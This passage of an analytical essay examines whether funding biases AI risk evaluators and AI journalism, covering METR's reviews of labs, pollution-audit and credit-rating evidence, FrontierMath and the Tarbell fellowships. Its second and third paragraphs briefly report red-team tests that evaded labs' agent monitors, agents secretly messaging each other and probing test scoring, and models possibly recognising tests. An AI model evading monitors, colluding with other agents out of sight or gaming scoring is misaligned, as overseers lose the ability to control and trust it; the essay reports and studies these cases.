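| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Agents could plausibly go rogue on a small scale but couldn't hide it on a large one | Mixed |
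| August 2026 | OpenAI | About 700 of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | No |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | The method of its misalignment assessment is questionable, but the risk is low | Mixed |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Its monitoring system has a number of new vulnerabilities | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Its models are improving about twice as fast as before | Unclear |

The sabotage reviews are the most favourable to Anthropic. A sabotage risk report is the company's argument that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against its users. For the first review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both sides revised their documents during the review. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its verdict depended on a checklist of assumptions that it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but METR couldn't publish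 the answers.

The next review was easier to check. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revised version that it received on 3 March. It published both reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can check whether METR softened its assessment after Anthropic made its changes. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an AI-written summary, mentions concerns that the model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in the tests less reassuring, and that it might have misbehaved without anyone noticing.

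METR's review in May was much less favorable. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any of the company's weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR held that view even in its updated review, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) also told readers to rely on its original review, of the report as Anthropic first submitted it, whereas an evaluator that wanted to protect its client would have pointed them to the updated one.

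The two tests of monitoring systems allow a rough comparison between labs. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent someone to run a similar three-week test at OpenAI. Both labs' systems had vulnerabilities that METR described as novel. Bass's theory suggests that METR would go easier on Anthropic. These tests show no sign of that, though METR may have left out details that would separate the two labs.

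METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, embarrassed OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate.

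The May review is evidence against the idea that METR criticizes OpenAI harshly because it favors Anthropic. METR's coverage of the two companies is also uneven, with five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in its list of updates since October 2025 and none of any other lab's. Anthropic therefore receives more of both METR's praise and its criticism than any other lab.

METR has told the public three times that the danger from a leading company's models was small. These findings don't show that METR is lenient, because they could be correct. They are also evidence against the charge that METR exists to spread alarm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summed up the third finding, from October 2026, by saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed the conclusion.

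### The November report and its redactions

In an estimate published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

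It isn't clear whether Anthropic wanted METR's finding publicized. Its chief executive had called for a slower industry two months earlier, so the finding made him look inconsistent. But the company's shares were about to go on sale, and investors tend to like a company that is getting faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

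The most impressive numbers METR was given came from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR's own estimate was still higher than the 1.7 times in one of Anthropic's system cards, because METR had also counted models that weren't out yet.

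The redactions are more worrying than the finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. "We redacted a lot," wrote McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation.

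This review began before the embedded agreement and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new terms, but it does show the kind of redaction they would have to prevent. The reported grounds for removing material from the embedded team's work don't include commercial sensitivity. If Anthropic had applied those grounds strictly in November, it would have had to leave in much of what it removed, unless the evidence counted as details of model architecture. The team's first report with a contested redaction will help show what Anthropic counts as such details.

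### What the published record leaves out

METR is fairly open about redactions. For its Frontier Risk Report on four labs, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing the labs had removed was important to its conclusions. In November it said the opposite about Anthropic. The contrast makes both statements more believable, but METR can make such statements only about documents it publishes.

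Until the October agreement, Anthropic could veto at least some reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR starts ten reviews of a lab and six turn out harsh. If the lab blocks three of the harsh ones, the public sees four mild reviews and three harsh ones, and concludes that METR is balanced and the lab is doing reasonably well. The real record has a roughly similar mix of mild and harsh reviews, but it would also look that way if no lab had ever blocked one.

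METR might also tone down a sentence in a draft before the lab asked it to, or decide not to investigate something because asking would cause trouble. These omissions would leave even less trace, and the people involved might not notice they were making them. Labs can also stay out of a report. xAI has supplied METR with access and tokens, but it wasn't among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, so the report doesn't cover how xAI monitors its own agents.

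METR's confidentiality rules cover some of the information that would help outsiders judge its independence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR itself, and covers its funding and its relationships with labs as well as secret models. An organisation that handles a lab's secrets needs such rules, and some donors have good reasons for privacy. But the rules also let METR decide how much outsiders learn about its funding and lab relationships, the two things critics most want to check.

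METR could narrow this gap without revealing any secrets by stating every few months whether any lab had blocked a review, cut one short or refused access that METR considered important. If a lab's contract forbade this, METR could publish the statement for the other labs only, and readers would draw their own conclusions about the missing lab.

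## Does who pays the tester change what the tester finds?

METR refuses money from labs because it assumes payment could compromise its findings. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluators, for example by assigning the payer at random. Researchers in other fields have studied the same problem, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, an arrangement known as the *client-pays model*. By 2009, plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

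Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
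2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

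The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often under the new one, so the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors took part.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the drop, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping extreme readings reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and her colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

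This is strong evidence that having the client pay can corrupt an audit and that a different arrangement can largely fix the problem. It doesn't show which of the arrangement's four parts were responsible, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

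### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They first charged the investors who used the ratings, and later the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years only Moody's had a reason to please issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

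Comparing the same bonds rules out a general improvement in companies' finances, but S&P could have changed something else in 1974. However, its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which counts against this explanation. The higher ratings could still be more accurate if S&P had previously been too harsh. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, offers some evidence against that kind of explanation. Companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often.

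Going back to charging investors wouldn't make credit ratings neutral, because investors already own some bonds and would like them to look safe. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters paid by investors were likely to lean towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Having donors or insurers pay for AI tests may not make the tests neutral either. An insurer that covered a lab's losses would want to know about real dangers, but it might also like an alarming report that justified a higher premium.

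The evidence on drugs covers far more studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 76% and 80% of sponsored studies would be. There was too little evidence on harmful side effects to show a difference either way.

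Some of the gap may arise because companies choose promising drugs to test. The reviewers graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Some fields show no clear effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funder and conclusion. But 80% of the industry trials reached positive conclusions, compared with 64% of the 11 non-industry trials, which were too few to rule out a substantial bias.

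Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the gap, which is the most useful result for AI. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a result, including how it frames the question and describes the findings. In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run every test competently after the lab had steered it towards the less revealing ones, or summarise worrying results in reassuring language. A reader who checked only the evaluator's methods wouldn't notice either problem.

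### Why leniency can pay

A tester with a bad result can report it plainly or soften it. Suppose that plain reporting makes the lab more likely to drop the tester by a probability *p*, and that the tester's future work for the lab is worth *V*. Suppose also that someone exposes a softened report with probability *q*, and that exposure costs the tester *L* in lost clients and reputation. Softening pays when:

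*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

In this invented example, a tester's future work for a lab is worth $2 million. A harsh report raises the risk of losing that work by 30 percentage points, so the expected loss is $600,000. Softening the report carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the tester $8 million, so the expected loss is $400,000. Softening therefore leaves the tester $200,000 better off on average. The figures in the variations below are also invented.

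| Arrangement | Expected loss from a harsh report | Expected cost of softening | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab chooses and pays the tester | $600,000 | $400,000 | Softening |
| The lab can also block publication, so exposure falls to 1% | $600,000 | $80,000 | Softening, by a wide margin |
| Repeat tests raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $600,000 | $1,600,000 | Plain reporting |
| The lab would struggle to replace the tester, so *p* falls to 5 points | $100,000 | $400,000 | Plain reporting |
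| Someone else assigns the tester, so *p* falls to zero | $0 | $400,000 | Plain reporting |

Defenders of the client-pays model usually argue that a rating agency would never risk its reputation, on which its whole business depends, for one fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument and cites the bond studies as evidence against it. In the formula, a large *L* restrains a tester only if *q* isn't tiny. Defaults eventually expose a lenient rating agency, but if a tester overlooks a model's ability to help build a weapon, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, or forever.

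Leniency can spread even if testers don't make this calculation, because labs can keep rehiring the gentler ones. Duflo and her colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat result is more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed.

*V* also includes access to unreleased models, so changing who pays the tester would leave part of the problem unsolved unless it also changed who decides which testers get access.

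### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over payment in AI testing concerns a mathematics benchmark, not a safety test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished problems of which existing models solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

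Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

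The dispute began when one of Epoch's contractors posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contractor wrote that OpenAI's role hadn't been made clear to the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems. Some contributors objected that they had thought the problems would stay private, and said they might not have taken part if they had known a lab would get them.

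Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. The contract would then explain why the mathematicians weren't told that the sponsor was OpenAI, but not why many didn't know there was a sponsor.

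Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but the promise was only verbal. OpenAI has denied using them to guide o3's development. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that even without training on the problems, a lab could repeatedly run experimental models on them and keep whatever raised the score, giving it an advantage over other labs that couldn't do this.

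The 50 held-back solutions were supposed to allow an independent check. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that this was inadequate because OpenAI would still see the text of those problems in advance. His objection is sound, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to work out the answers. It doesn't show that OpenAI did so. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he personally believed the score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

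Epoch published the results of its own test in April 2025, and the public version of o3 scored about 10%. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because the model, the computing effort and the set of problems may all have differed from those in OpenAI's test. But Epoch was willing to publish a number that made its client look worse. OpenAI's money doesn't seem to have changed what Epoch found, but it paid for early access to the questions, and the contract delayed public disclosure of the funding.

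Epoch AI now discloses much more about FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its page for the hardest part of the benchmark, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch also reports there that it found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected or removed them in June 2026. Those errors may have affected comparisons between models more than the funding did.

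Epoch AI's *Funders* names donors who have given $70,000 or more and clients whose projects were worth at least $30,000. It lists OpenAI as a client three times, twice for work in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. Epoch doesn't say how much any of them paid, so readers can't judge how much it depends on their business.

Its donations are easier to assess. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which the page lists an amount. By these figures, Epoch depends far more on one grantmaker than METR does, although it has attracted less criticism for it. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether it owns shares in companies whose models it tests. It could fix this by adding a short list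 of the stocks to the page.

### Where AI testing differs

An auditor in Gujarat had nothing obvious to gain by calling a clean plant dirty, but an AI tester might gain from finding danger. An alarming report can bring a nonprofit more donations and persuade labs and governments to order more tests. Irregular and Apollo Research also sell tools that protect or monitor AI systems, and frightened customers might buy more of them.

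In the invented example, the tester would no longer profit from softening a harsh report if publishing it as written brought in new work or grants worth an expected $300,000. But the prospect of that money would also give the tester a reason to exaggerate a minor problem. The pressures to soften and to exaggerate won't necessarily cancel out, because the first depends on a particular lab and the second on the wider market for tests.

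A factory always wants a low number, but a lab may want its model to score high on a hacking test when safeguards are off and low when they are on. Anyone looking for bias should examine the two kinds of result separately, because opposite biases could cancel out in an average.

Repeat checks will also be harder to interpret. In Gujarat, a second team measured the same chemicals at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks and with the same technology. But two honest teams can get quite different results from the same AI model because one spends longer testing it or prompts it better. A tester who reports a lower risk than a second team may therefore have been less skilled, not lenient. Over many tests, however, a lenient tester's mistakes would mostly favour its clients, while an honest but unskilled tester would understate the risk no more often for its clients than for other labs.

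Finally, Gujarat had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could shut a plant down. Plants cleaned up only where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An accurate report on an AI model may have little effect if the lab can publish it alongside the model and change nothing.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The combination of pooled fees, random assignment and repeat tests has the best evidence. Duflo and her colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. Pooling fees doesn't help much if plants can still pick their auditor, and repeat tests do less good if auditors can still win business with a reputation for leniency. Even randomly assigned auditors would skip measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

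Pooling fees would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay testers at a fixed rate. Random assignment would be much harder, because some areas of risk have only one or two established testers. It would need at least three or four qualified teams for each type of test, and the fund might have to pay some of them to stay ready between jobs.

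Repeat tests look most promising in the short term because they don't require a large pool of testers. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, without the first team knowing in advance which ones. That team shouldn't compete with the first for contracts, which is why the engineering colleges were a good choice. Government institutes could repeat the tests for AI models if labs gave them enough time with the final model.

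The evidence for rotating testers is mixed. Mählmann found that credit rating agencies give their long-standing clients better ratings, even though those clients don't default less. That is a reason to limit how long a tester can stay with one lab. But Gujarat already barred auditors from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its audits were still largely fictional. When the client picks the replacement, it may just switch from one lenient auditor to another. Rotation would also waste a tester's knowledge of a lab's earlier models. A lab could instead keep its regular tester and bring in a different second team each year.

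The case for publication rights rests mostly on what is known about how sponsors influence research. Outsiders are more likely to spot a softened conclusion if the tester can publish without permission, especially if it also publishes the underlying results. METR's October agreement with Anthropic moves in this direction. But a tester with the right to publish can still lose its next invitation, and nobody appears to have measured how much difference the right makes.

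Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular remedy, but it can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar better suggested a figure to them. The experimenters paid some advisers according to how accurate the volunteers' estimates were, and others according to how high they were.

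Advisers who profited from high estimates inflated their suggestions, and inflated them more when the volunteers knew about the conflict of interest. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect their advice to be discounted, and because they feel the warning gives them permission to be biased.

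Guessing the value of coins is very different from testing a frontier model. The volunteers were amateurs with little to go on besides the advice, while some readers of AI safety reports are experts who can check the reasoning. Professional investors also seem to account for conflicts of interest better. In Mählmann's study, they demanded a discount on bonds from companies that had long relationships with their rating agency. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a paragraph disclosing conflicts at the end of a system card solves the problem.

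Disclosure also lets people refuse to take part, but only if it comes before they start work. If Epoch had named OpenAI at the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to write problems for the company. The experiment didn't measure this purpose of disclosure.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Private auditors would use confidential information to check labs' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

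Brundage and his colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2 gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet perform an audit at Level 3 or 4. The labels would be useful even without new laws, because a reader can't easily tell a two-day check from a deep investigation when both appear in a system card as "external testing".

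The proposal would protect auditors' independence by making them disclose their financial relationships and by imposing standard contract terms, so that labs couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. It would also make people wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. The wait would be painful in a field where testers and labs recruit from the same small group, but it would stop a reviewer from negotiating a job with the company under review.

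The proposal is more tentative about payment. It says that alternatives that make auditors less dependent on their clients "should also be urgently explored." Given the evidence from Gujarat and the bond market, payment and selection deserve at least as much attention as disclosure. Standard terms would help with selection, but a lab could still choose the most lenient of several auditors offering the same contract.

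Brundage and his colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since a 2002 law. That board can investigate audit firms, fine them and decide which of them may do the work. In the earlier formula, this raises both *q* and *L*. The 2002 law still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had asked for mandatory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. A similar body for AI would do more good if it also repeated some of the tests itself or assigned another team to do so.

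The authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch, all of which could get more work if audits became routine. The paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with everything in it, or endorsement by the author's employer. A few of the recommendations, such as the waiting periods and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, would work against existing testers' interests. But accreditation could also protect them from newcomers, particularly if they helped to write the standards. A new body could limit this by letting any team qualify through blind trials on models with deliberately planted faults. The trials would show which testers miss things, including testers that labs favor.

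## Can reports of AI risk be trusted when interested parties write or fund them?

Most people learn about AI risk from system cards, news stories, academic papers and the occasional employee who quits in public. Almost everyone behind these accounts has some stake in the subject.

### Labs reporting on themselves

By the time a lab writes a system card, it has decided which dangers to test for, which version of the model to use, whether to switch off the safeguards and how much effort to put into the tests. Any of these choices can change the result, even if every sentence in the card is true.

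The number of attempts is a simple example. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. All three figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions. If a criminal could try fifty times without getting caught, the 92% figure would be the most relevant. A lab that wants to reassure the public would rather publish the 5% figure, though it might prefer the 92% figure when selling the model to security companies.

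Labs also choose what to leave out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. The index also covers many topics besides danger, such as training data and computing power, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is hiding a dangerous ability.

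In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of the seven companies it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had reported substantive tests for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it has a reason to find fault, but anyone can check this finding against the companies' own documents. The other four may have run such tests without reporting them.

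Labs that publish more give critics more to question. Anthropic's report laid out an argument for its conclusion about automated research, so METR could object that the report didn't support that conclusion. Meta's short statement about its model's break-in gave critics much less to examine. Ranking labs as safer when they admit fewer faults would therefore put some of the most secretive ones near the top.

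### Tarbell's money and its firewall

Newsrooms are short of money, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, offers them reporters whose salaries it pays. Under the center's *Fellowship* terms, fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, sometimes with an extra year. They earn between $75,000 and $135,000. Hosts have included CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review.

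Tarbell now also funds newsrooms directly and has pledged $10 million for this by the end of 2027 (Tani, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). The first grants went to two projects at the American broadcaster NPR. NPR's podcast Machine Gods gets $480,000, and NPR gets a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, 2026).

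Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022, of which $23.1 million (89%) came from Coefficient Giving. In September, Protos found only two direct awards, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient Giving's archive. The database may include later or indirect grants, but Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, so losing that money would clearly hurt it.

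An early grant also shows what the funder hoped to achieve. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended $575,000 for the fellowship through Training for Good. The figure later rose to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy placed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." A newspaper editor would be right to ask about that cause before accepting a free reporter, though it doesn't show that anyone told a fellow what to write.

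Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, described a "strict firewall" to Tani (2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*) and said that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said that Tarbell fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

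The firewall protects individual stories, but Tarbell also helps decide who becomes a fellow. It interviews applicants before the newsrooms do and teaches the training course. Tarbell says it looks for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", and there is no evidence that it rejects sceptics. But reporters who think AI risk is nonsense may be less likely to apply, so the fellowship could change how newsrooms cover AI even if the firewall always works.

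Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that criticised the limited outside testing of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) is unusually open. It states the editors' belief that transformative AI is possible and could bring serious risks, names Coefficient Giving as the main funder, and bars staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder, but as worded, the promise doesn't cover companies in which a funder's backers own shares. Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares, so a Transformer story about Anthropic could follow the rule without mentioning that holding, which many readers would want to know about.

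### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised the company. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that it featured the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the tie. It apparently didn't challenge the reporting, and declined to comment when Tani asked about its complaint. The tie was also fairly weak. Manifund's database records $150,000 from the institute, under 1% of Tarbell's total, although the share would have been larger in 2025 if much of Coefficient Giving's money arrived later.

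An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of examining itself. Tani wrote that fellows had produced real scoops, and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking on reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He disclosed that his employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

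### Is the funded coverage any different?

Nobody appears to have systematically compared Tarbell-funded stories with similar unfunded ones. The nearest attempt, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But the examples include deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the electricity used by data centres. Reporters with no connection to Tarbell regularly write about these, and few of these topics particularly concern effective altruists. Without a count of what other AI reporters covered, the review can't show that the money affected the fellows' coverage.

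Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) has the same weakness. It criticizes coverage of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who resigned on 12 November over a relationship that The Wall Street Journal had linked to Chinese intelligence. The newspaper later walked back key parts of its story, and Nvidia reinstated him. Transformer's editor had called for Huang to resign, and Machine Gods had given the story five of its first 11 episodes. But the resignation of one of the most important people in the industry was major news. The podcast's coverage would suggest bias only if comparable podcasts without Tarbell money had given the story much less time.

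The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* focuses on Tarbell's separate grants for individual articles, which average more than $7,600 and can reach $20,000. A grant of that size could matter a great deal to a freelancer, but readers can't tell from the amounts alone whether the articles are slanted or how many weeks of work each one took.

The only favourable comparison is just as informal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell and wrote that its journalists' articles typically had far fewer factual errors than those of the average journalist he had dealt with. He is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research, but he was explaining why he had supported Tarbell, and his company benefits when reporters take its findings seriously.

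A proper study would collect every story that fellows published during their placements and match each one with a story by an unfunded reporter at the same outlet, on the same or a closely related event. Someone would remove the bylines and funding notes so that the scorers couldn't tell which stories were by fellows. The scorers would record whom each story quoted, whether the company got a fair chance to reply, how likely the story made any harm sound, and how many facts were wrong.

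At least two people should code each story. If they agree in a proportion *p*ₒ of cases and would agree in a proportion *p*ₑ by chance, a standard measure of their reliability is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Coders who agreed on 85% of stories when chance alone would give 60% would score about 0.63, which is respectable but not excellent.

If 60% of unfunded stories and 70% of funded ones treated AI mainly as a danger, the study would need about 350 stories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, so each would have to supply about 22 stories. That number could be higher because stories by the same reporter tend to resemble each other.

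Matching stories by topic would also hide any effect on the choice of topics, where donors may have the most influence. Researchers could check for this by comparing each newsroom's whole AI coverage before, during and after a placement. Assigning fellows by lottery among suitable newsrooms would be a better test, and Tarbell could do this whenever more newsrooms wanted a fellow than it could supply.

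### Researchers with industry ties

An academic who studies AI may have worked for a lab, hope to work for one, or depend on one for grants and computing credits. A paper lists each author's current employer, but readers can easily miss these other ties.

The best recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In 2026 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the research they examined in leading journals had ties to the industry through past funding, collaboration or employment. The papers did not disclose most of those ties, and some reviewers and editors had undisclosed ties as well. Meta and Google fund research in both fields, so it would be surprising if AI research had no such problem, but the rate could be quite different.

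In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched public records for the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The study did not measure whether faculty failed to disclose these ties, and the professors with traceable funding may not be typical.

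Neither study settles whether industry money changed any conclusions. The same rules should apply to academics who take grants from Coefficient Giving, since a donor worried about AI can create the same kind of pressure as a company that doesn't want regulation.

### Jacob Coxon's shares

Courts have traditionally given extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them, because people seldom invent such statements. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest recent example in AI. Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested, or become his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

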